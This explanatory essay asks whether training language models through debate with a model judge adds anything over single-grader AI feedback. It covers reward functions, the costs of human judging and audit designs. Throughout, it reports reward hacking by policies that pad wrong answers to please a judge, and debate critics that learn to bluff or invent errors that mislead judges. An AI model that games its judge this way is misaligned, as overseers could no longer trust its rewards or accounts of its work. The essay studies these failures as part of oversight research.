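# Whether debate judged by a language model adds anything over AI feedback

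## How AI feedback and debate each turn an answer into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model receives a question and samples an answer, something outside the model assigns that answer a number called the reward, and an update rule shifts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. The model being trained is called the policy. After many thousands of rounds, the policy produces whatever tends to earn reward. The update rule doesn't specify what makes an answer good, so the reward has to, which is why so much research goes into where the reward comes from.

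For a few tasks, a short program can supply the reward. If a maths problem has a known solution, the program compares the policy's final answer with it and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This is a verifiable reward, and training on it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most things people want from a language model, such as a fair summary, sound advice or a sensible research plan, have no answer key, so a person or a model has to read the answer and judge it. AI feedback and debate are two ways of doing that. In both, the judge is the person or model whose verdict becomes the reward.

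### From human feedback to AI feedback

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions replace human judgments while the policy trains. RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of human labels, according to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced AI feedback as an alternative.

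Bai and colleagues wanted to train a model to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label any answers for harm. They wrote a "constitution" of roughly ten principles in plain English. They then sampled pairs of answers to prompts that were likely to provoke harmful replies, and asked a language model, in a multiple-choice question, which answer in each pair better fit a principle. They trained a reward model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness, then trained the policy against the reward model. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. In the terms of a later overview, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), RLAIF replaces the probability that a human prefers one answer to another with the probability that a model does, so any bias in the model can distort what the policy learns.

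*Constitutional AI* also has an earlier stage in which a model criticises its own drafts and rewrites them. The model is then trained to imitate the rewritten drafts. This stage superficially resembles debate, but the model earns no reward for finding faults, and no judge reads the criticism.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google tested whether replacing human labels with a language model's labels lowers quality. They trained one policy on each set of labels and asked human raters to compare the results. On summaries, the raters preferred the AI-feedback policy to a baseline trained on neither set of labels 71% of the time, and the human-feedback policy 73% of the time. On helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%, and neither difference was statistically significant. The AI-feedback policy gave harmless answers 88% of the time, against 76% for the human-feedback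 policy. Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling by model cost less than a tenth as much as human annotation. On these tasks a rater can mostly tell which answer is better by reading both, so the results provide little evidence about answers with errors that a reader would miss.

Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. In this method, a language model rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. This method did at least as well as the longer procedure. It is also the easiest version of AI feedback to compare with debate, because the policy is trained directly on the score from a single judge that sees only the question and the answer.

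### Debate as a training game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly, four years before RLAIF had a name. Two models see the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making brief statements. A human judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each model is trained to win, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Usually one model plays both sides and learns from both, a method called self-play that is also used to train Go and chess programs.

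Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One model proposes Alaska, and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time. The second points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped reading one statement earlier would have ruled the other way. The exchange follows one line of dispute to a point the judge can settle, without listing everything relevant to beaches and climate. The hope behind the proposal rests on their claim, which they treat as an empirical matter, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

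*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes debate as a scalable oversight method, meaning one that aims to let a less capable evaluator supervise a more capable model. The evaluator was originally a person, but Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short and suggested training a model to predict human verdicts. In current experiments, the judge is usually a language model from the start. The one experiment in Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper also involved no humans. Two programs argued over which digit an image showed, revealing one pixel per turn for a total of four or six, and a small image classifier judged the debate. The researchers trained the classifier beforehand and did not update it afterward. Such a judge, which receives no updates while the policy trains against it, is called a frozen judge.

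The form of debate most directly comparable with AI feedback differs a little from the 2018 game. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), only one debater, the proposer (called Alice), gives an answer. The other, the critic (Bob), responds to it, and in some runs the proposer then gets a rebuttal. In the 2018 game, both debaters choose what to argue and may even give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. But a critic rewarded when the judge rejects the answer has a reason to attack correct answers too.

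### One question through both methods

Kenton and colleagues print a transcript that makes a good test case. It is about a problem in which a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in the order 1 to 9. Whenever there is time, the secretary takes the top letter and types it. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed. The task is to find how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon.

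The policy answered 128. Its reasoning was that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still on the pile or already typed, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible piles. Letter 9 then arrives, and the secretary types it first and the rest of the pile from the top down, so each pile yields exactly one order. The policy counted the piles correctly but got letter 9 wrong, because it may arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary may have typed it before lunch. If *k* of the first seven letters are left, letter 9 can take any of *k* + 1 places in the order or be absent from it, which makes *k* + 2 orders for that pile. Summing over all 128 piles gives 704.

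Call the question *x* and the written solution *y*. Under AI feedback the judge reads *x* and *y* and nothing else, and the reward is

*J*(*x*, *y*),

the judge's score for that answer to that question. In the set-up of Kenton and colleagues the judge, a smaller model than the policy, reads each solution eight times independently, votes each time on whether the final answer is correct, and the reward is the share of votes in favour. Six votes out of eight pay 0.75. This transcript comes from a run with a single grader. The vote that Kenton and colleagues print went to the policy: the judge retraced the argument about piles, repeated the assumption about letter 9, and called the reasoning sound.

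Under debate the same solution goes to the critic before it goes to the judge. No critic took part in that run, so the critique has to be an imagined one. It might run: "Suppose letters 2 and 5 are left. The solution allows only the order 9, 5, 2. But if letter 9 arrives after the secretary has typed letter 5, the order is 5, 9, 2." Call this text *c*. The judge now reads all three pieces, and the score is

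*J*(*x*, *y*, *c*).

The proposer receives this score, *r*, and the critic receives 1 − *r*. If six of eight votes now go against the answer, the proposer gets 0.25 and the critic 0.75. The two rewards always add up to 1, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. To use the critique, the judge only has to check that one particular order can happen, which is much easier than counting all the possible orders to find 704.

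The transcripts for another question contain a real critique. The task was to minimise a product of two sums of fractions, and the proposer had based its answer on a boundary value for one of the sums. The critic, limited to 100 words, objected that no three positive numbers reach that boundary. The judge worked through the algebra, confirmed the objection and correctly ruled against the proposer.

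### What each reward pushes towards

Written as goals, the two methods differ by one term. Under AI feedback the policy moves towards the answer that looks best to the judge:

choose *y* to maximise *J*(*x*, *y*).

Under debate the proposer moves towards the answer whose score survives the strongest critique:

choose *y* to maximise the minimum, over all critiques *c*, of *J*(*x*, *y*, *c*).

AI feedback and debate can favour different answers even when they use the same judge. Suppose, hypothetically, that the judge scores a polished wrong answer at 0.9 and a terse correct one at 0.7 when it sees no critique. AI feedback then favours the wrong answer. If the best available critique lowers the wrong answer's score to 0.2 and the correct answer's only to 0.6, debate favours the correct answer. This result depends entirely on the scores after critique. If a clever enough critique could lower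 the correct answer's score to 0.1, debate would favour the wrong answer, because neither formula includes a term for truth, which affects the reward only through how the judge reacts.

The second goal is a graded version of the win condition in Irving and colleagues, whose idealised judge says only yes or no. The proposer wins a two-step debate if some answer gets a yes from the judge whatever the critic replies. If the proposer can also give a rebuttal, it picks the best reply to the strongest critique, and the critic has to anticipate that reply.

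No training run finds that minimum, because the critic is an imperfect model that samples one critique, while the formula ranges over all of them. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the critic and proposer are the same model, with the same weights but different prompts. About half of each training batch trains the model as proposer and the other half trains it as critic, while the judge stays frozen. The two roles adapt to each other during training, so each learns against the other's current behavior, which may be far from the best possible play.

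### What remains after training

The critic is used only during training. Irving and colleagues remark that at test time it is enough to stop once the answers have been given. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that accompanies the paper of the same name, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they keep only the proposer's first response. The aim is a policy that answers well on its own, and the critique and any rebuttal exist to make the reward more accurate during training. The extra turns therefore add no computation when the model is in use.

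Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to an attorney who argues as forcefully as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie. They would therefore count a training run as a success if the proposer steadily improved, even if the critic was obnoxious. They also allow for using the full debate at run time to catch bad behaviour in a deployed model, but only after both debaters have trained for it.

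A separate line of work, which includes *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), uses "debate" for a method in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, and revise, usually until they agree. In one example, the copies must count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy first answers 225 and the other 595. After reading the second answer, the first copy changes its own to 560 and then to the correct 595. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy on school maths problems was 85%, compared with 77% for a single copy and 81% for a majority vote. Kenton and colleagues cite later work that found no advantage over majority voting when both methods get the same number of model responses.

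This kind of multi-agent debate happens at run time, for every question, and doesn't change the model's weights. The copies are meant to agree rather than compete, and no judge picks a winner. Findings about it therefore don't apply to debate used as a source of reward.

### Reward hacking and consultancy

Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. The solution with the answer 128 shows signs of it. After the derivation, the policy adds several paragraphs reviewing its own work, including the views of an imagined opponent who "can't find flaws" and an imagined judge who finds the logic clean. None of this bears on letter 9. One wrong answer that the judge accepts is only a false positive, and every kind of judge produces some. It becomes reward hacking when training reinforces the pattern, so that the reward rises while the quality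 of the answers stays flat or falls. This happens readily with single graders.

The other term, consultancy, refers to a baseline for measuring what an opponent contributes to debate. One expert argues for one answer and nobody argues against it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this baseline. In its version, a human judge chooses between two answers to a question about a short story that the judge cannot read. The consultant can read and quote the story, and argues for a randomly assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge may ask questions. The consultant gets twice as much space per turn as each debater would, so that consultancy and debate contain the same total amount of argument.

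Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of human feedback, with a model that tries to mislead the judge in half of all sessions. It is therefore a harsher baseline than AI feedback, where a single grader hears no advocate and reads an answer from a policy that may well be right most of the time. A judge can do better with debate than with consultancy simply because the consultant misled it. To show that debate adds something over AI feedback, an experiment has to include the single grader as well.

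## The argument that a model judge reduces debate to AI feedback

If the same language model is the sole grader in one training run and the judge of a debate in another, a sceptic can fairly ask what the second run adds. This complaint circulates online as a quip (one commenter wrote that methods of this kind look like "RLHF with extra steps"). No named author seems to have argued it in full, so the version below is a reconstruction, made as strong as possible.

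1. Human judging is too slow and costly to supply rewards for training, so a language model has to judge.
2. The reward is then one model's opinion of an answer, which is what AI feedback means.
3. Whatever the critic points out, a single grader could find for itself with the same amount of computation.
4. The judge's weaknesses limit both methods, because every reward passes through its verdict.

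Therefore debate adds only cost.

Kenton and colleagues mostly accept premise 1. An AI agent's attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and nobody can judge that much text quickly. They expect developers to use each generation of models to reward the next, while people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol. Debate may lose something valuable when a model gives the verdict instead of a person, but the same is true of AI feedback.

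The conclusion is also right that debate takes more resources and is harder to train, so a developer should drop the critic if it contributes nothing. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate needed more training steps than the single grader to reach its best accuracy. Only half of each batch trained the proposer, and they cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable. Both roles shared one set of weights, so learning to criticise could interfere with learning to solve problems. Separate weights would have doubled the memory. Debate also made the code more complicated.

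### Why premise 3 carries most of the weight

Premises much like 2 and 4 also hold for a human judge. If a person judges, the reward is one person's opinion, and that person's weaknesses limit both RLHF and debate. But the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues is hardly a roundabout form of RLHF, because they hoped that a person could follow a dispute about an answer that the person couldn't assess alone.

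Replacing a human judge with a model affects premise 3. People can't read ten times as carefully on request, but a developer can let a model reason for ten times as long, or sample it ten times and combine the verdicts. If the model then finds everything the critic would have found, the critic is only a less convenient way to add computation.

The judge that Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) trained in *J1* is a serious candidate for such a grader. They used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason before giving a verdict. The judge learned to do much of a critic's work itself by drawing up its own criteria, writing a reference answer, correcting its first assessment and giving feedback on weak answers.

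Still, premise 3 doesn't specify which model does the extra computing. The critic is usually a copy of the policy, which is usually more capable than the judge, and a smaller model may miss what a larger one finds even if it reasons for longer. The sceptic can reply that a copy of the policy should do the grading, but that grader would need to improve as the policy does. A frozen copy doesn't improve, and an updated copy needs some signal about which of its verdicts were right, which is missing on tasks without an answer key. A debate critic instead trains on the judge's verdicts, which are available for every answer, though they may be wrong.

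A grader can also miss errors that it is able to find. In the problem about the nine letters, the judge had the whole solution but still repeated the false assumption about letter 9. Unlike a frozen grader, a critic is rewarded for searching harder. This doesn't refute premise 3, because testing it requires experiments that give both sides the same amount of computation.

### Three meanings of "reduces"

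Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion is unclear, because "debate reduces to AI feedback" can mean that debate is a form of AI feedback, that it gives the policy the same reward function, or that it doesn't train a better policy than AI feedback does.

Debate with a model judge is a form of AI feedback, since a language model's verdict supplies the reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes its protocols as "a ladder of RLAIF-style reward labelers". They include a single grader, a form of consultancy, and debate, all with the same judge. But classifying them together doesn't show which one produces better rewards.

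Mathematically, debate and AI feedback do not in general have the same reward function, because the judge's score after a critique, *J*(*x*, *y*, *c*), can differ from its score without one, *J*(*x*, *y*). Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published a best-of-N study of debate in 2026, describes the version without a critic as "equivalent to training directly with the judge's reward".

A careful sceptic has a comeback. Treat the critic and the judge as one unit that takes in a question and an answer and returns a score:

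*G*(*x*, *y*) = *J*(*x*, *y*, *c*(*x*, *y*)),

where *c*(*x*, *y*) is the critique that the critic writes for that answer. The inputs to *G* are only the question and the answer, so debate is AI feedback after all, with *G* as the grader.

This is correct for a frozen critic, but the conclusion still doesn't follow. *G* is a different grader from *J*, and it may be a much better one. If the critic trains alongside the policy, *G* also changes as the critic responds to the answers the policy has learned to give, whereas a frozen grader's errors remain for the policy to find. Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless training includes some countermeasure, and they offer debate as one.

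Whether debate trains a better policy is an empirical question, and the answer doesn't follow from the other two or from any definition of AI feedback. Two different reward functions can lead to the same policy if they rank the answers alike, and a different reward function can also lead to a worse policy. Kenton and colleagues report that debate trained a more accurate policy on their maths problems.

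### When a critique changes what the policy learns

Extending the earlier example, in which the judge preferred a persuasive wrong answer to a correct one, shows exactly when a critique helps. The policy gives one of the two answers, and the table shows the judge's scores, which are again invented.

| | No critic | Honest critic | Bluffing critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
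| Persuasive wrong answer | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Let *p* be the probability that the policy gives the correct answer. Without a critic, its average reward is

0.7*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*) = 0.9 − 0.2*p*.

This average falls as *p* rises, so training pushes the policy towards the wrong answer. With the honest critic, the average is 0.3 + 0.3*p*, so training pushes towards the correct answer. With the bluffing critic, it is 0.3 − 0.1*p*, so training again pushes towards the wrong answer, but half as strongly as in the original case.

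For the general condition, let *a* be the correct answer's score without a critic and *b* the wrong answer's. Critiques lower these scores by Δ*a* and Δ*b*. Debate ranks the correct answer first when *a* − Δ*a* > *b* − Δ*b*, which rearranges to

Δ*b* − Δ*a* > *b* − *a*.

The right-hand side is the wrong answer's initial lead, which is 0.2 in the example. The left-hand side is how much more the critiques subtract from the wrong answer than from the correct one. This difference exceeds 0.2 for the honest critic (0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5) but not for the bluffing critic (0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1).

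So a harsh critic isn't necessarily useful, since one that takes 0.3 off every answer leaves the policy's incentives unchanged. Some bluffing is tolerable, because the ranking in the example stays correct as long as the correct answer keeps a score above 0.3. But debate can also do damage when the single grader already ranks the correct answer first, because critiques that lower that answer's score much more than the wrong answer's will reverse the ranking.

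The condition concerns how the judge ranks the answers, and the ranking can improve without the verdicts becoming more accurate. Suppose the bluffing critic lowers the correct answer's score only to 0.35. A judge that accepts any answer above 0.5 now rejects both answers, whereas without a critic it accepted both. It gets one verdict out of two right in either case, yet the policy now learns to give the correct answer. Arcadia Alignment likewise points out that, in training generally, the proposer can become more accurate even if the judge doesn't.

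Best-of-N shows this clearly, because it keeps the top-scoring answer however small the margin. Say the policy gives the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time, and the single grader scores the wrong one higher. If the grader picks the best of ten samples, it picks the wrong answer 1,023 times out of 1,024, since the correct answer is picked only when all ten samples are correct. If the correct answer instead scores 0.35 and the wrong one 0.3, the correct answer is picked 1,023 times out of 1,024.

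Under debate's reward, whether the critic is honest or bluffs depends more on the judge than on the critic's character. The critic earns 1 minus the proposer's score, so against the correct answer an honest critique earns 0.4 and a bluff earns 0.8. A critic that can produce both will tend to learn to bluff. The honest column is therefore realistic only if the judge checks bluffs and dismisses them. A rebuttal might also help. If the proposer exposes the bluff and brings its correct answer back to 0.5 while the wrong answer stays at 0.3, debate ranks them correctly again.

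### Judges and critics for which the sceptic is right

With some judges and critics, the condition is impossible to meet or makes no difference. A judge that already sees every flaw ranks the correct answer first without help. A critic can at best leave that ranking unchanged, so in that case debate adds only computation.

The two methods also have the same reward function if the judge ignores critiques, because *J*(*x*, *y*, *c*) then equals *J*(*x*, *y*) for every critique. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case close to this in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a write-up of their experiments for a general audience. A program gave the right output for inputs of 1 and above but failed on 0, and the critic pointed to that input. The judge drew up a table of checks in which the row for 0 relied on a special case that the code did not contain, and it dismissed the objection with high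 confidence.

In another of their cases, by contrast, the critic led the judge to the correct verdict. A programming problem asked for a tree (a branching structure of connected nodes) whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. A node's subtree is the node and everything below it. The proposer's solution ruled out only totals smaller than the number of nodes, *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and accepted the solution. When the critic supplied the correct minimum and a failing case, the judge rederived the minimum, traced an input with three nodes and a requested total of 3, found that no three-node tree could have a total below 5, and rejected the solution.

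This bears on premise 4 because the judge could do the arithmetic, but without the critic it never tried the input that mattered. A judge can be weak at finding errors yet able to check them once they are pointed out, and only a weakness in checking limits debate and AI feedback equally.

A judge that always sides with the critic is no better than one that ignores the debate. If the critic always attacks, every answer scores 0 and the policy gets no training signal. If the critic may also endorse an answer, the critic decides every verdict, and debate becomes AI feedback with the critic as the only grader. That could still be an improvement when the critic is the stronger model, but the judge is redundant.

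The critic may also share the judge's blind spots and miss the flaw that makes a wrong answer persuasive to the judge. Δ*b* then stays near zero, and the wrong answer keeps its initial advantage. This is a concern for the experiments so far. In all five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic and the judge came from the same family of models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. Kenton and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their policy and judge have similar architectures and training data. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone and the judge verifies the critic's claims instead of summarising them. These conditions exclude most of these failures.

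### The "scaffolded grader" objection

In the protocol of Elasky and colleagues, the critic reasons about the proposer's answer, decides whether it agrees, and argues for its decision, so it doesn't have to attack the answer. They designed it this way for a fair comparison with consultancy, in which no model has to defend an answer it would not endorse.

Julian Michael, who co-wrote *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, objected to this in a 2026 online discussion of the work. He wrote that the protocol "doesn't sound like adversarial debate, it just sounds like a scaffolded grader". A scaffold is a fixed arrangement of prompts and model calls. He acknowledged that the consultancy baseline seemed more realistic in some ways, but argued that research on scalable oversight needs to test the adversarial setting.

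The researchers accepted the description and called their protocol collaborative. They said they hoped to run reinforcement learning on both this version and a zero-sum one, though it might be expensive. They also outlined a reward scheme for the collaborative version. When the proposer and the critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong, and otherwise neither gets anything.

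This scheme removes the critic's incentive to attack a correct answer with an honest critique, but not its incentive to bluff. Suppose a critic that disagrees earns +1 if the judge sides with it and −1 if not. If it wins with probability *q*, it earns 2*q* − 1 on average. Against the correct answer in the invented example, an honest critique wins with probability 0.4 and earns −0.2, so the critic does better to agree, as long as the judge will then accept the answer. Under the zero-sum reward it would have attacked anyway. But a bluff wins with probability 0.8 and earns 0.6, while agreement never earns more than 0, so the critic still does better to bluff if the judge is usually fooled.

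Michael's label is accurate. An untrained critic and a frozen judge together form a fixed grader, the *G* of the sceptic's reply. Elasky and colleagues found that this grader labelled answers better than their baseline on three of the five pairings, which is evidence that a critique can improve a verdict. But their experiments don't show whether the grader would stay accurate once a policy was trained against it.

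### What makes a critic adversarial

A critic might count as an adversary because of its prompt, its assigned side, or its reward. In experiments without training, the critic is adversarial mainly because of its prompt. Arcadia Alignment's prompts describe the critic's role as "purely adversarial" and forbid it to concede. The only further pressure comes from selecting the critiques that lower the proposer's score most.

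Training weakens the prompt's effect on the critic. Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts. "Honest Broker" told the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, while "Incentive-Aligned" told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Both critics earned a reward of 1 − *r* and ended up behaving the same way. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

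The proposer also learned to disregard an instruction to give wrong answers, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. The researchers call this a relatively mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a disposition acquired in earlier training. In an apparent exception, a critic instructed to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training, but the judge kept believing them, so the reward did not discourage them.

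Assigning sides guarantees that somebody argues for each answer, but it doesn't determine how hard they try. In earlier training experiments, including those of *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, each debater had to argue for one of two given answers, and half the time it was the wrong one. At least under training, the reward makes the critic an adversary. Kenton and colleagues assigned the critic no answer, and it still argued hard against the solution because it got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected it.

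How much the policy gains from having a critic is less clear. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues either allowed draws or used a frozen critic, and the results were no better than with a single grader. They infer that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, by contrast, adding a prompted critic generally made the proposer more accurate, but optimising that critic made no clear difference. If full training followed the same pattern, a scaffolded grader would supply most of the benefit. The sceptic would then be nearly right that the contest adds nothing, though wrong to say the same of the critique.

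## What human judges cost and what is lost without them

Premise 1 of the sceptic's argument was that human judging is too slow and costly to supply rewards. Whether that is true depends mostly on how much the judge has to read. Suppose a training run takes 1,000 steps and each step needs verdicts on 512 transcripts. If a person needs ten minutes per transcript, the run needs about 85,000 hours of judging. Employing 43 people full time for a year to do this would be expensive but possible.

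*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) paid people an average of £16.93 an hour to read a debate between two models and decide which side was right. At that rate, the 85,000 hours for the training run would cost about £1.4 million. The paper's five experiments recruited about 690 people but kept only 507 responses, partly because some people failed an attention check or rushed. With similar losses, the run would cost nearly £2 million. A large AI company could pay that for an important model, but hardly for every experiment.

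Now suppose that each transcript records an AI agent's work and runs to a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one person needs 50 hours to read it. The run then needs over 25 million hours of judging. Hiring more people doesn't solve the problem, because each step has to wait for its verdicts, and at 50 hours per step, 1,000 steps take almost six years even if the judges read around the clock. Several people could divide up a transcript, but then nobody would have read all of it.

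So premise 1 is false for short answers but true for long agent records, unless the judge can skip most of the reading. Developers can also have humans judge only some of the transcripts. RLHF already works this way, since a reward model does the scoring during training.

### Time and effort in human debate studies

Ten minutes is a plausible estimate of the time a human needs to judge a short debate. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues on questions about short stories, sessions averaged about 1,000 words, or four minutes of reading. The judge also wrote comments and questions to the debaters, and gave a probability for each answer after each round. The debates in Carro and colleagues' experiments were shorter, with three turns per side and at most 100 words per turn.

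Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment picked the right answer in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies, a statistically significant difference. Debates also took less of the judges' time, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 and 68% as much text. Consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, but without an opposing debater, judges couldn't tell what a dishonest consultant had left out. In 52% of the wrong verdicts on consultancies, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), 75% of the human judges surveyed found debates easier to judge than consultancies.

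An opponent can therefore make human judging cheaper and more accurate, provided the debaters are good. When GPT-4 argued, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, and the debates were hardly any shorter than the consultancies. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations and engaged poorly with the other side's arguments. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so this result is weak evidence about current debaters.

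Human judging also requires more than the hours spent judging. Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions with 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and took nearly a year to get from the first pilots to the final results. A judge must not know the answer beforehand, or the verdict won't depend on the debate. But judges learn about a subject as they hear debates on it, so a large run needs a constant supply of unfamiliar questions.

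Human judges also try to save effort. Michael and colleagues deducted 0.05 points from the judge's score for each extra round. By their reckoning, a judge who was 90% sure should have asked for another round if it would add just two percentage points. Yet in a third of the wrong verdicts on debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, before the debaters could respond. In 38% of the wrong verdicts, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater. The two best judges made no mistakes in the 36 debates they judged between them, so part of the cost of human judging is finding people that good.

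### How little of a debate a person has to read

Long records are impractical for humans to judge, but they are also where a debater can save the judge the most reading. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge saw only 3.5% of the story on average. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how small that share can get in principle.

Two debaters argue opposite answers to a yes/no question about an input of *n* bits. They take turns writing messages, and the judge may read only some of the bits in the input and the messages. The question's Debate Query Complexity (DQC) is the smallest number of bits the judge has to read so that the debater on the correct side can win whatever the opponent does. The messages can be any length, because DQC counts only what the judge reads.

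The main technique is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of *s* gates computes the answer, and each gate turns two bits into one. Alice, who argues that the answer is 0, writes down the output of every gate. Bob, who argues that it is 1, points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then three more bits: Alice's output for the gate and its two inputs. This gives

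DQC ≤ log₂ *s* + 3.

If the true answer is 1, either Alice wrote 1 as the final output, which Bob can point out, or she made a false step somewhere. If the true answer is 0 and Alice computed honestly, every gate passes the check and Bob has nothing to point to.

The judge can't read much less than this. If he reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those he has already read, there are fewer than 2^ℓ positions he could ever look at. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, those positions must include all *n* bits, so ℓ must be at least log₂ *n*.

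For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs to read around 20 bits, however complex the problem. Strictly, 20 is the minimum for a question that depends on every bit of the input. With cross-examination, the number grows with the size of the computation, from 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates to 43 for a circuit of a trillion. Even 43 bits is very little to read to check a trillion steps.

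In a debate about an agent's record, the critic is meant to find the relevant page so that the judge reads only that page. A critic might claim that at step 41,200 the agent deleted a failing test instead of fixing the program. If a person can check such a claim in one minute, 512,000 verdicts take about 8,500 hours, however long the records are. Human judging would then be affordable even for the million-token records, but only under debate, because a person grading alone has nobody to point out the right page.

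This idea is hard to apply in practice because the theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and the dispute has to come down to something the judge can check in one place. A judge can check for a deleted test this way, but a misleading impression may come from the whole report. In 2018, Irving and colleagues raised a related worry about a hypothetical debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory, such a judge loses nothing important, but they suspected that people restricted this way would make more mistakes.

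Checking a logic gate also takes no human judgment, since a program can do it. A developer would want a person to answer questions such as whether deleting the test was acceptable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) therefore treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question, and looks for protocols that consult it as rarely as possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems both questions about human values and whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

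### Judges trained on human verdicts, audits and rules

Training a model judge on a sample of human verdicts is the least labor-intensive way to keep people involved. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* fine-tuned GPT-4 on 851 debates and 760 consultancies, using a human judge's verdict and confidence for each. At ten minutes apiece, that is about 270 hours of human work, compared with 85,000 for the illustrative run. The resulting judge's confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly. An untrained judge can be far worse. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael recalled that the model judge in an earlier experiment had accepted a lone consultant's answer about 90% of the time.

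A judge trained in this way learns how people responded to the debaters in its training sample. As the debaters improve, they will produce arguments unlike any in that sample, and the judge's verdicts on those will be guesses about what people would think. Michael and colleagues proposed that people keep judging new debates throughout training, both in new subject areas and whenever the debaters improve. They also warned that a judge as capable as the debaters may predict the verdict from information learned earlier and disregard the debate. Training on human verdicts instead of correct answers might reduce this problem, but they weren't sure it would solve it.

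In his talk, Michael said he expected debate to need many people in the loop and about as much investment as developers put into RLHF. That would require more than collecting a few hundred hours of verdicts once to produce a permanent judge.

Audits need fewer human verdicts, but they don't supply the training reward. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes an audit design in which a model rates every item, people rate a subsample, and a formula gives the number of human ratings needed for a chosen statistical power. The design has people rate more of the kinds of items on which the model's ratings predict human ratings poorly. It is meant for evaluating AI systems, but a developer could check a training judge in the same way. Auditing 1% of the illustrative run would take about 850 hours with short transcripts and 256,000 hours with million-token records.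 With records that long, even an audit would need a person or model to direct people to the parts worth reading.

An audit also comes after the judge has given out the rewards. If it shows that the policy has been fooling the judge, the developers have to change something and train again. Kenton and colleagues expect people to keep a role that includes such revisions, and they made one themselves. In early runs the critic learned to mislead the judge and accuracy collapsed, so they limited the length of the critic's visible argument. Writing that rule took hardly any human time. But they knew that accuracy had collapsed because maths problems have answer keys, and on a task without one, only human verdicts could have revealed it.

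### People and models judging the same debates

All these arrangements leave most verdicts to a model, so it matters whether debate helps a model as much as it helps a person. Carro and colleagues tested this in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and the imaging of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, one arguing for the true statement and the other for the false one. The judge chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

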